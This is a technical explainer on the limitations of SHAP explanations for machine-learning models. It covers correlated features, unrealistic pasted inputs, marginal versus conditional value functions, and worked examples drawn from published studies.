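# Limitations of SHAP: correlated features, unrealistic inputs and the lack of causal meaning

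## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is now one of the most popular methods for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It gives each input feature a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction. SHAP calculates these numbers with a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. Several researchers had already applied this rule to machine-learning models when *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave the approach its present name and form.

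Applying Shapley's rule to a model requires an assumption about what the model would output if some of its inputs were unknown. Different assumptions can give different SHAP values for the same prediction, and much of the criticism of SHAP stems from this.

### The quantity to divide

The trained model $f$ turns $d$ feature values into a single number. The instance $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is the case whose prediction someone wants to understand, and $X$ is a random case from the data, so $E[f(X)]$ is the average prediction. SHAP divides the gap $f(x) - E[f(X)]$ among the $d$ features.

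*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts the probability of a person crashing his car. The SHAP values for that person sum to the difference between his predicted probability and the average for everyone with a driving licence. A driver of average predicted risk therefore has SHAP values that sum to zero, although individual values may be large and cancel each other out.

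SHAP values are in the units of the model's output, which are not always the units a user expects. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the values for a classifier built with XGBoost, a common package for tree-based models, add up to log-odds by default. A user who wants to compare the total with a probability has to convert it first.

### The Shapley value

A coalitional game consists of a set of players and a function $v$ that gives what each group $S$ of players, called a coalition, could earn by itself. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose profit on a given day is $v(S)$, where $S$ is the set of employees who chose to work that day. The marginal contribution of player $i$ to a coalition is the extra that $i$ brings, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, which usually depends on who is already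 there. Shapley's solution has the players join one at a time and gives each player the average of what they add over all possible orders.

Lundberg and Lee used a small game of this kind in an experiment with human subjects. Three men answer a set of questions and win money according to the highest score among them. The first man gets five right, the second four and the third none, so together they win five dollars. The first man adds five dollars if he arrives before the second and one dollar if he arrives after him. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so his Shapley value is three dollars. The second man adds four dollars if he arrives before the first and nothing if he arrives after him, so his value is two dollars. The third man never adds anything, so his value is zero.

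For $d$ players the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$. The fraction is the share of all $d!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. Aas and colleagues write the sum out for three players: the empty coalition and the coalition of both other players each have weight 1/3, and each of the other players alone has weight 1/6. Coalitions of size zero, one and two thus carry the same total weight, and the pattern holds for any number of players. (Semivalues, a wider family of rules, allow other weightings.)

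In SHAP, the players are the features. A coalition $S$ is the set of features treated as known at one step of the calculation, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only those features are known.

The argument for using this rule is that only the Shapley value satisfies four axioms at once. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole, here the prediction minus the average prediction. It holds because in any single order each marginal contribution starts where the previous one ended, so they sum to the full prediction minus $v(\emptyset)$, the value with nothing known. Symmetry requires equal shares for two features that add the same amount to every coalition. The dummy axiom requires a share of zero for a feature that adds nothing to any coalition, like the third man above. Additivity requires that if one game is the sum of two others, a player's share in it is the sum of that player's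 shares in the two. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so additivity lets one compute SHAP values for each tree and average those.

Lundberg and Lee base their own uniqueness theorem on slightly different properties. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's SHAP value not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as it did before.

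All of these results take $v$ as given. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that researchers had already put many different functions $v$ into the same formula, with very different results, and that the uniqueness theorem does not determine which $v$ to use. They add that the axioms constrain $v$, which need not share the properties of $f$. For example, a feature absent from the model's formula is intuitively a dummy, but depending on how one constructs $v$, it can still change $v$ and so receive a nonzero share.

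### Why a model needs a value function

Unlike a company, which can open with half its staff, most trained models need a value for every feature before they return an output. As Chen and colleagues write, "Machine learning models are not coalitional games by default." Someone has to supply the value function, the rule that determines the model's output when only a coalition's features are known.

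Absence has an obvious meaning for a few features. A second story in Lundberg and Lee's experiment involved a sickness score that depends on fever and cough, and a patient can have no fever. But every patient has an age and a blood pressure, so "unknown" has to be defined differently for such features.

One early approach trained a separate model on every subset of the features. This requires $2^d$ models, about a thousand for ten features, and the result describes that whole family of models more than the one in use. Another approach needs less computation because it keeps the original model and replaces the features missing from a subset with values from a fixed reference case, or baseline. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary this can be, using a linear model that takes height, weight and gender as inputs and a baseline of all zeros. Gender's share of a man's prediction is 0 if men are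 coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1 and the model's coefficients are changed to match, even though the two models make identical predictions.

One remedy, which SHAP uses, is to average over many plausible replacement values instead of relying on one. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists 26 explanation methods, including SHAP, that simulate the removal of features, and defines each method by three choices, one of which is how it removes them. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that split a prediction into parts, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider the value function often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based explanation.

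### Marginal and conditional value functions

Two ways of averaging dominate the literature. Write $x_S$ for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the unknown features. The marginal value function is

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where the unknown features follow their ordinary distribution, without regard to the known ones. The conditional value function is

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr],$$

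where the unknown features follow the distribution they have among cases that share the known values.

Suppose a model uses height and weight, and a person is two metres tall but their weight is unknown. The marginal version uses weights from the whole population, including those of very short people, while the conditional version uses only the weights of people two metres tall.

The marginal version is easy to compute. For each row in a sample of cases, called the background data, one copies the row's values into the unknown features, keeps the known features as they are in $x$, and runs the model. The average output is the estimate of $v(S)$. Because all the unknown values in a run come from the same row, the unknown features keep their natural relations to each other, but not to the known features. If the known and unknown features are strongly related, some of the resulting inputs are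 off-manifold, meaning combinations that the data never or almost never contain.

The conditional version needs the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones for every coalition, and the data do not provide these distributions directly. Few people in any dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall, to use Chen and colleagues' example, so an average over exact matches would include only a handful of people, or only the person whose prediction is being explained.

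If the features are independent, the distinction disappears. The conditional expectation is an integral of the model's output over the unknown features, weighted by their density given the known values:

$$E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] = \int f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\, p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\, dx_{\bar S}.$$

If the features are independent, the known values carry no information about the rest, so $p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$ equals $p(x_{\bar S})$ and the integral becomes the marginal one. The two versions then agree on every coalition and therefore on every SHAP value. They can also agree when features are dependent, although Sarpong and Commey write that they agree only under independence. For a linear model, the conditional version depends only on the average of the unknown features given the known ones, so the two versions still match if knowing one feature changes the spread of another but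 not its average.

### What Lundberg and Lee defined and what they computed

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation. Because these values are hard to compute exactly, they listed feature independence as an optional simplifying assumption. Under that assumption, they replaced the conditional expectation with the marginal one. Their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, is therefore meant to estimate conditional SHAP but computes marginal SHAP. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows this mismatch in a table comparing the value function proposed for each method with the one it estimates.

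Aas and colleagues distinguish this substitution from another approximation in the same algorithm. The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, so exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about ten features. Kernel SHAP therefore evaluates only a sample of coalitions and estimates the Shapley values by weighted linear regression. A larger sample reduces the sampling error but not the error from assuming independence, because that assumption changes the quantity being estimated. Some researchers dispute calling this an error and consider the marginal quantity the better target.

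The current SHAP library offers both versions for tree-based models. It defaults to the marginal version if the user supplies background data (the documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 random samples). Without background data, it follows the branches of the trees and weights them by the number of training examples that went down each one, a procedure that Kumar and colleagues class as conditional. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) describes the marginal version as the default in recent releases, which is true only when the user supplies background data.

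Two users can thus report "SHAP values" for the same model and mean different things. Researchers disagree about which definition is the usual one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal value function the most common, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional formulation standard.

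### Confusing terms

The word "marginal" has two unrelated meanings here. A "marginal contribution" is, as in economics, the extra value that one more player adds. The "marginal" in "marginal SHAP" comes from statistics, where a marginal distribution is the distribution of some variables without regard to the others. Conditional SHAP also averages marginal contributions in the economic sense.

Many authors call marginal SHAP "interventional" and conditional SHAP "observational". The term "interventional" comes from the study of causality, where intervening on a variable means setting its value rather than observing it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, justify the marginal value function in these terms, but they distinguish the true features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the program. The marginal value function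 describes an intervention only on those numbers. Typing a different income into a form leaves every other field as it was, whereas a real rise in income might also change a person's savings and address. *FADO* (2026), a paper on learning causal explanations, expresses the same restriction as a causal graph in which no feature influences any other, and notes that this is generally not the graph behind the training data. Chen and colleagues prefer the name "marginal" because it avoids the ambiguity of "interventional".

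### A worked example

An example model with two features is $f(x) = 1.5x_1 + x_2$. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.6. For the instance $x = (0.5, -1)$, the prediction is $1.5 \times 0.5 - 1 = -0.25$. The average prediction is 0, so SHAP divides the difference, −0.25, between the two features.

Two features form four coalitions. Because the model is linear, the marginal value function in effect sets an unknown feature to its overall mean of 0.

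| Known features | Calculation | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 × 0 + 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1.5 × 0.5 + 0 | 0.75 |
| $x_2$ | 1.5 × 0 − 1 | −1 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1.5 × 0.5 − 1 | −0.25 |

If $x_1$ joins first, it moves the value from 0 to 0.75, and $x_2$ then moves it to −0.25, a contribution of −1. If $x_2$ joins first, it moves the value from 0 to −1, and $x_1$ then raises it to −0.25, a contribution of 0.75. Both orders give the same contributions, so the averages are 0.75 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. They sum to −0.25, as efficiency requires.

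The order makes no difference because the model is linear. For any linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$, a feature's marginal SHAP value is $\beta_i(x_i - E[X_i])$, its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Aas and colleagues prove this for independent features by showing that the contribution is the same for every coalition. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) points out that the marginal version gives the same answer when the features are correlated. The paper also reports a simulation with the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the point (1, 1, 1), where every feature has mean 0. The conditional version returned the marginal values, (1, 2, 3), when the features were independent, but the credit shifted between them when they were correlated.

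Marginal SHAP does not use the correlation of 0.6 in the two-feature example, so it would still return 0.75 and −1 if the correlation were 0 or 0.99.

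## How SHAP creates unrealistic inputs when features are correlated

Ignoring the correlation did no visible harm in the two-feature example, because a linear formula responds to $x_1$ the same way whatever the value of $x_2$. People mostly use SHAP on models that lack this property. A neural network may be accurate for ordinary cases but return almost arbitrary outputs for combinations of values that never occur, and marginal SHAP averages over both kinds of output.

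### The pasting step

For each coalition, marginal SHAP replaces the instance's values for features outside the coalition with values from rows of the background data, then runs the model on the resulting hybrids. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) call this splicing in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* and illustrate it with an image of a handwritten digit, whose pixels are the features. Each hybrid is a jumble of some of that digit's pixels and pixels from another image.

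A hybrid can also turn out realistic by luck, as *RelShap* (2026) points out. How often this happens depends on how strongly the known and unknown features are related. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, work this out for programs that detect malicious files from features such as byte statistics, section headers and lists of imported functions. All of these come from the same file, and compressing or encrypting the file changes many of them at once. If the known features come from one file and the rest from another, independently chosen file, the hybrids follow the distribution

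$$Q_S = P(X_S)\,P(X_{\bar S}).$$

The distribution of the hybrids equals that of real files, $P(X_S, X_{\bar S})$, only if the two blocks of features are independent, meaning their mutual information is zero. Mohseni and colleagues write that no real file would produce such hybrids, but the proof shows only that the two distributions differ when the blocks are dependent. When the dependence is weak, most hybrids look ordinary individually but occur in the wrong proportions.

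Truly impossible hybrids arise when one feature is a function of others. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with two independent, normally distributed features and a third that an analyst has constructed as their product, $x_3 = x_1x_2$. Suppose the instance is (1, 2, 2) and the background row is (−1, 0.5, −0.5). Both satisfy the identity. The eight coalitions give these inputs:

| Known features | Input to the model | $x_1x_2$ | $x_3$ |
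|---|---|---|---|
| none | (−1, 0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| $x_1$ | (1, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| $x_2$ | (−1, 2, −0.5) | −2 | −0.5 |
| $x_3$ | (−1, 0.5, 2) | −0.5 | 2 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | (1, 2, −0.5) | 2 | −0.5 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | (1, 0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 2 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | (−1, 2, 2) | −2 | 2 |
| all | (1, 2, 2) | 2 | 2 |

Only the empty and full coalitions satisfy the identity. A different background row would not help, because with continuous features the chance that a random row makes any of the other six coalitions satisfy it is zero. Each marginal contribution compares two coalitions that differ by one feature, so with three features at least one of the two is among those six. Every term in every SHAP value for this model therefore depends on an input that cannot occur.

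Some implementations draw each unknown feature separately instead of copying them all from one row. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley explanations with human analysts, notes that this amplifies the problem because it also breaks the relations among the unknown features. In the table, separate draws would make even the first line unrealistic, and the value of the empty coalition would in general no longer be the model's average prediction. The analysts nevertheless rated this variant the clearest.

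### Extrapolation

Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit the outcomes at the training points. In regions without training points, nothing constrains the output directly, so it depends on how that type of model extends the pattern it learned. Statisticians call this extrapolation. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, use it to explain the failures of an older group of methods. The best known, permutation importance, shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much the model's error grows. Like marginal SHAP, it pastes values from one case into another. If a model uses both gender and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

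One of their simulations trained a random forest on 200 points whose outcome depends only on $x_1$. The data also include an irrelevant feature $x_2$ whose correlation with $x_1$ is 0.9, so the points lie along the diagonal of a square and leave two corners nearly empty. Among the training points, the forest's predictions correctly changed with $x_1$ and hardly at all with $x_2$, but in the empty corners they changed with both. A decision tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each one, so a rectangle that covers the corner with high $x_1$ and low $x_2$ must extend far enough to include some training points. In some trees it extends towards points where both features are high, and in others towards points where both are low. The forest averages these trees, so $x_2$ appears to matter in the region that shuffling fills with points.

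Hooker and Mentch also generated data from a linear formula with ten features. Five of them had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. With independent features, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all led to the correct ranking. When two of the features with coefficient 1 had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the forests and networks placed these two above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with coefficient 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for linear regression. In a variant of the simulation, larger samples removed the distortion at weak correlations, but at strong ones it persisted even with 5,000 observations. They conclude that the distortion requires both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination they describe as very common.

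These simulations concern permutation importance, and SHAP combines its pasted inputs differently. In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, an extended version of the paper, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) say only that some implementations of Shapley values share the same structure and can mislead in similar ways.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They computed SHAP values for models of the Boston Housing data, which has 506 records, 13 features and an average house value of about 22.5 (in thousands of dollars). One model, a linear regression that also included products of pairs of features, predicted well on held-out data, with an $R^2$ of about 0.92. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0, the property-tax rate received a SHAP value of 448. By efficiency, the SHAP values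 of the other twelve features must then add up to roughly −465. The inputs used to compute the property-tax value included one for which the model predicted about −1000, a house value of minus one million dollars.

Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation had little effect overall for a neural network and a random forest trained on the same data. The difference makes sense, because a product of two features, as in the regression, can go far beyond its usual range when the two values come from different houses. A random forest returns averages of outcomes in its training data, so it cannot predict −1000. The regression's high accuracy on held-out data did not reveal the problem, because the held-out houses were real.

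### Models that agree on all the data

The ambiguity is clearest when two features are exact copies. Suppose a dataset records the same temperature from two perfect sensors, so that $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, and both have mean 0. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ then return the same output for every case that can occur. At (1, 1), for example, all three return 1.

Marginal SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean, which is 1 here, and returns:

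| Model | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, −1) | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| $10x_1 - 9x_2$ | 1 | 19 | 10 | −9 |

The values in each row add up to 1, so they satisfy efficiency and the totals show no sign of a problem. The differences come entirely from inputs such as (1, −1), which marginal SHAP creates by keeping $x_1$ from the instance and taking $x_2$ from a background row where both features are −1.

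Adding more features to the model does not reduce this effect. Each time marginal SHAP computes a marginal contribution for one of two identical features, it evaluates the model on an input that combines the true value of one with a pasted value for the other. If the feature's twin is already in the coalition, this is the input before the feature joins. Otherwise, it is the input after the feature joins.

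Data cannot show which of the three models is right, since they fit equally well, so the result depends on details of the training method. Among models that fit perfectly, a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients would favour $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, which gives each feature a SHAP value of 0.5. Boosted trees, which add small decision trees one after another, must use a single feature at each split. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes the choice between strongly correlated features as effectively arbitrary. According to the paper, changing the random seed, the learning rate or the depth of the trees can swap such features in a SHAP ranking while accuracy stays about the same.

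*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on a breast cancer dataset and measured how often correlated features swapped order in the SHAP ranking. The perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped in 48 percent of comparisons, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Mean radius and mean perimeter, with a correlation of 0.99, swapped in 28 percent. Each ranking may describe its own model faithfully, but it does not support a claim that one measurement matters more than the other for diagnosis, since another training run could reverse the order.

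Frye and colleagues generalise the argument. Suppose $d$ underlying variables determine $n$ features, apart from a little noise, where $d$ is smaller than $n$. The data then lie on or near a surface with $d$ dimensions, called the data manifold, and satisfy $n - d$ constraints of the form

$$\Psi_k(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 0.$$

The left side of each constraint is zero on the data, so adding any multiple of it to any of the model's inputs does not change the predictions for real cases. In the example with two identical features, the constraint is $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, and adding nine times its left side to $x_1$ gives $10x_1 - 9x_2$. For the product feature, the constraint is $x_3 - x_1x_2 = 0$.

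Frye and colleagues count one free coefficient for each pairing of a constraint with an input, which gives a class of indistinguishable models with $n(n-d)$ dimensions. The full class is larger because the multiplier can be any function of the features. Conditional SHAP gives all of these models the same explanation because it evaluates them only on the data manifold, while marginal SHAP can give each a different one. Marginal SHAP can therefore misrepresent how much a model's predictions depend on a sensitive attribute such as sex, because its explanation also reflects the model's behaviour outside the data.

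Exact constraints are an idealisation. If two sensors' readings differ slightly, the models $x_1$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ no longer make identical predictions, and we could tell them apart with enough data. But smaller differences require more data, and a wide range of models may fit a real training set almost equally well.

### Errors against a known answer

Researchers rarely know the correct explanation of a prediction, so it is hard to tell how often pasted inputs lead to wrong explanations. Frye and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the reason for each prediction was clear. It contained 10,000 points with 20 features each. For each point, they drew a hidden value of 0 or 1. In 99 percent of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of this value. In the remaining 1 percent, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They varied the standard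 deviation of the noise, $\sigma$, from 0.01 to 0.15.

Frye and colleagues then trained an isolation forest, a model that detects outliers by how quickly random splits separate a point from the rest. It classified every point correctly at every noise level. Outliers in this dataset are outliers because of their first five features, so an explanation was counted as wrong if those five did not receive the five largest SHAP values. Marginal SHAP was wrong for a quarter of the outliers at minimal noise and for two-thirds at $\sigma = 0.15$. In one case, the seventh feature received a larger value than three of the five responsible ones. Drawing the missing features conditionally led to far fewer errors at all noise levels.

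This happens because pasting creates new outliers. Take an outlier whose hidden variable is 0, with its first five features near 1 and the other fifteen near 0. A coalition of ten of those fifteen features contains nothing anomalous. But the hidden variable is 1 in about half of the background rows, and pasting the remaining features from one of those rows gives ten values near 0 and ten near 1, a worse mismatch than in the original outlier. As a result, the forest's outputs for these coalitions looked nothing like its outputs for ordinary points. Adding one of the five responsible features to such a coalition makes little difference because the input is already anomalous, so some of that feature's credit goes to other features.

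This test is severe because twenty near-copies of a single variable are more strongly correlated than the features in most datasets, and because an explanation counts as wrong if even one of the top five features is misplaced. The error rates show that SHAP can fail even when the model is perfectly accurate, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it will fail on other data.

Frye and colleagues also examined global values, which they calculated by averaging the SHAP values for the predicted probability of the correct class over all cases in a dataset. These values add up to the model's accuracy above a baseline, where accuracy is measured by picking each class at random with its predicted probability. Ideally, each feature's value would therefore be its share of the accuracy. They trained a neural network to classify abalone, a type of shellfish, as younger or older than the median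 age from eight physical measurements, including four weights and three lengths that are tightly correlated. Marginal SHAP gave one measurement a large negative value, as if the network would be more accurate without it. With conditional SHAP, the global values were positive.

A small synthetic example in the same paper suggests how this can happen. One can think of its two features as disease severity and treatment intensity, and of the outcome as death. Severe cases receive more treatment, so treatment is positively correlated with death, but at any given severity, more treatment slightly lowers the risk. The global marginal value for treatment was negative. Frye and colleagues attribute this to the weight that pasting gives to rare combinations, such as mild cases with intensive treatment.

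Extrapolation is not needed for this result. If the probability of death were a linear function of the two features, the global marginal value of treatment would be

$$2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, y),$$

where $\beta$ is the coefficient of treatment $x$ and $y$ is 1 for patients who died and 0 for the others. This is negative whenever the coefficient and the correlation with the outcome have opposite signs, even if the model is correct for every possible combination. The negative value therefore undermines the reading of global values as shares of accuracy, but it is weaker evidence than the outlier experiment that the model behaved erratically on pasted inputs. The abalone result could have either cause, or both.

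### Tests with milder correlation

In a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino reported a simulation with correlations closer to those in economic and credit data. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset, while in the other most were weakly correlated, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, and a few were more strongly correlated. The outcome in both was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted model and a neural network, ranked the features with SHAP and three other methods, and compared each ranking with the true weights. They repeated all this 500 times.

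The rank correlation between the estimated and true order of the features was close to 1 for every method when the features were independent. When they were correlated, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had a negative correlation. Many rankings placed one of the three most important features far down the list or outside the top ten.

The range covers all four methods, not SHAP alone. The comparison with the true weights also does not show what causes the errors. A low score may mean that SHAP misdescribes the model, or that the model relies on a correlated substitute and SHAP reports this correctly. Either way, a reader who wants to know what drives loan defaults would be misled, even at correlations that many analysts would consider harmless.

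Correlation can also change SHAP values by shifting the average prediction, which SHAP uses as its baseline. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on two informative features, once with independent data and once with a covariance of 0.5, while keeping the true relation to the outcome the same. The SHAP values were smaller in the correlated case. The correlation had moved more of the data into regions where the predicted probability was high, which raised the average prediction. When the researchers explained the second network using background data from the uncorrelated set, the values looked essentially like those from the first network.

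The outcome was different when they added two features of pure noise and two redundant features, each a random linear combination of the informative ones. The redundant features changed the SHAP values substantially, and adding up the parts did not recover the original explanation. This fits the argument about constraints. Exact linear combinations leave most of the feature space empty, whereas a covariance of 0.5 leaves data in every region of the square for the network to learn from.

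SHAP rankings are also unstable in studies of real data, though the causes are harder to separate there. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four types of model on ten features of 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, to recognise those who had had a heart attack. The models were similarly accurate, but body mass index ranked third by SHAP for the boosted trees, seventh for a support vector machine, and last for the decision tree and the logistic regression. In a second dataset, on how satisfied 500 airline passengers were, seat comfort ranked fourth of 22 features for two models and sixteenth for the other two.

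Salih and colleagues attribute part of this to correlated features. They argue that a feature strongly associated with the outcome can receive a low score because a related feature has already accounted for its effect. They also note that marginal sampling introduces unrealistic cases. Neither dataset shows how much these cases contributed, because the four types of model may simply use different features, in which case their SHAP values should differ. The case studies are still a practical warning against reading a single model's ranking as a list of risk factors.

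### Are pasted inputs legitimate probes?

Defenders of marginal SHAP acknowledge that it uses unrealistic inputs, but consider them a proper way to find out what a function computes, since a program accepts any combination of numbers, whether or not it occurs in the world. Janzing and colleagues treat pasting as an intervention on the program's inputs, and point out that it requires only the causal knowledge that these inputs cause the output. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) similarly argues that behaviour outside the data is part of what an interventional method is meant to measure, and so cannot count as an approximation error.

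The three models with identical features support this position. The values 10 and −9 correctly describe the formula $10x_1 - 9x_2$, and an engineer would want to know them. If one of the two temperature sensors failed and returned 0 while the other read 1, this model would return 10 or −9, depending on which sensor failed, whereas a model that averages the two sensors would return 0.5. An explanation based only on past data could not reveal this difference, because the sensors had always agreed.

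Frye and colleagues respond that marginal SHAP is a poor experiment even for this purpose, calling it "perilously uncontrolled". An engineer who sets one sensor to 0 knows which input produced which output. Marginal SHAP instead averages over many hybrid inputs, some realistic and some impossible, in proportions that depend on the background data, and returns one number per feature. One can work back from that number to the coefficient of a linear model, but a neural network's output may vary widely in regions without training data, so one cannot tell whether a large SHAP value reflects the network's response to plausible changes or its behaviour on a few absurd inputs.

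Their experiment with images of handwritten digits illustrates how much information this can lose. The network they explained was 98 percent accurate on real images. With pasted pixels, it could make sensible predictions only when the coalition contained most of the image, and the marginal explanations were based mainly on these large coalitions. The maps assigned faint credit to pixels across the whole area of the digit. With conditional sampling, far fewer pixels were enough to change the prediction, and the strokes were clearly visible in the maps.

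The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hooker and colleagues distinguish auditing a trained model, which means summarising its behaviour as it stands, from trying to learn about the relationship it was trained to capture. The model's output for a pregnant man is a fact about the model in an audit, but it is a biased estimate of the underlying relationship because the training data contained nothing from which to learn it. The defence of marginal SHAP therefore works for audits, where Frye and colleagues' objection is that an average is a crude summary. The defence does not help someone who uses the ranking to learn which features predict the outcome in real cases.

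Users can check how strangely the model behaves on the inputs that SHAP pastes together. Borgonovo and colleagues plotted every prediction used to calculate the SHAP value of 448 and found values far outside the range of house prices, which exposed the problem. However, ordinary-looking predictions do not show that the inputs were realistic, because a random forest also returns plausible prices for impossible houses.

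## What changes when missing features are drawn conditionally

Conditional SHAP averages only over cases that share the known values, so it doesn't paste those values into other cases. In the two-feature model $f(x) = 1.5x_1 + x_2$ from the worked example, this changes the value of both coalitions with one known feature. The features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.6, so the expected value of one is 0.6 times the value of the other. If we know only that $x_1 = 0.5$, we expect $x_2$ to be 0.3. If we know only that $x_2 = -1$, we expect $x_1$ to be −0.6. Marginal SHAP would use 0 for the missing feature in both cases.

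| Known features | Conditional calculation | Conditional $v(S)$ | Marginal $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 × 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| $x_2$ | 1.5 × (−0.6) − 1 | −1.9 | −1 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1.5 × 0.5 − 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The order in which the features join now matters. $x_1$ adds 1.05 if it joins first and 1.65 if it joins second, when it raises the value from −1.9 to −0.25, so its average contribution is 1.35. $x_2$ contributes −1.9 if it joins first and −1.3 if it joins second, for an average of −1.6. The SHAP values (1.35, −1.6) still sum to −0.25, but both are further from zero than the marginal values (0.75, −1).

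Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a general formula for a linear model of two features with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation $\rho$:

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1 - \beta_1x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2x_2 + \frac{\rho}{2}(\beta_1x_2 - \beta_2x_1).$$

The first term in each is the marginal SHAP value, and the second is the credit that the correlation moves from one feature to the other. In the example, the correlation moves 0.3 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.6 of credit to $x_1$.

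Conditional SHAP spreads credit among correlated features when they push the prediction in the same direction. At the point (1, 1), for example, the marginal values are 1.5 and 1, and the conditional ones are 1.35 and 1.15. At (0.5, −1), the features push in opposite directions, which is unusual for a positively correlated pair. Because $x_1$ is above average, we expect $x_2$ to be above average too, so a value of −1 is more surprising and receives a larger negative share than it does under marginal SHAP.

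### One explanation for models that agree

When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are readings from two perfect sensors that always agree, the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ return the same output. Yet at the point (1, 1), marginal SHAP gives them the attributions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9). With conditional sampling, each reading determines the other, so every coalition except the empty one has the value 1 for all three models. Whichever feature joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, and averaging over the two orders gives (0.5, 0.5) for every model.

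Frye and colleagues used census data on 49,000 people to test whether this matters in practice. They trained a neural network to predict from 13 features whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when they switched a person's recorded sex. Both the original and the retrained network were 85 percent accurate, and they made the same prediction for 98.5 percent of people. But the retrained network's global marginal SHAP value for sex was zero. The conditional values were similar for the two networks, because the other features still carried much of the same information as sex. An auditor who saw only the marginal values could conclude that the retrained network treated men and women more equally, even though its decisions had hardly changed.

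Conditional explanations also help institutions that retrain their models regularly. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove that if two models' predictions are close on the data, their conditional explanations are close too. When features are dependent, the difference between the models' marginal explanations can be arbitrarily large compared with the difference between their predictions. These results apply to exact values, whereas estimates of both kinds vary from run to run, even for a fixed model. In tests on diabetes data, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that two runs agreed on the three most important features in 84 percent of comparisons for conditional values and 77 percent for marginal ones, although the two estimators used different numbers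 of samples.

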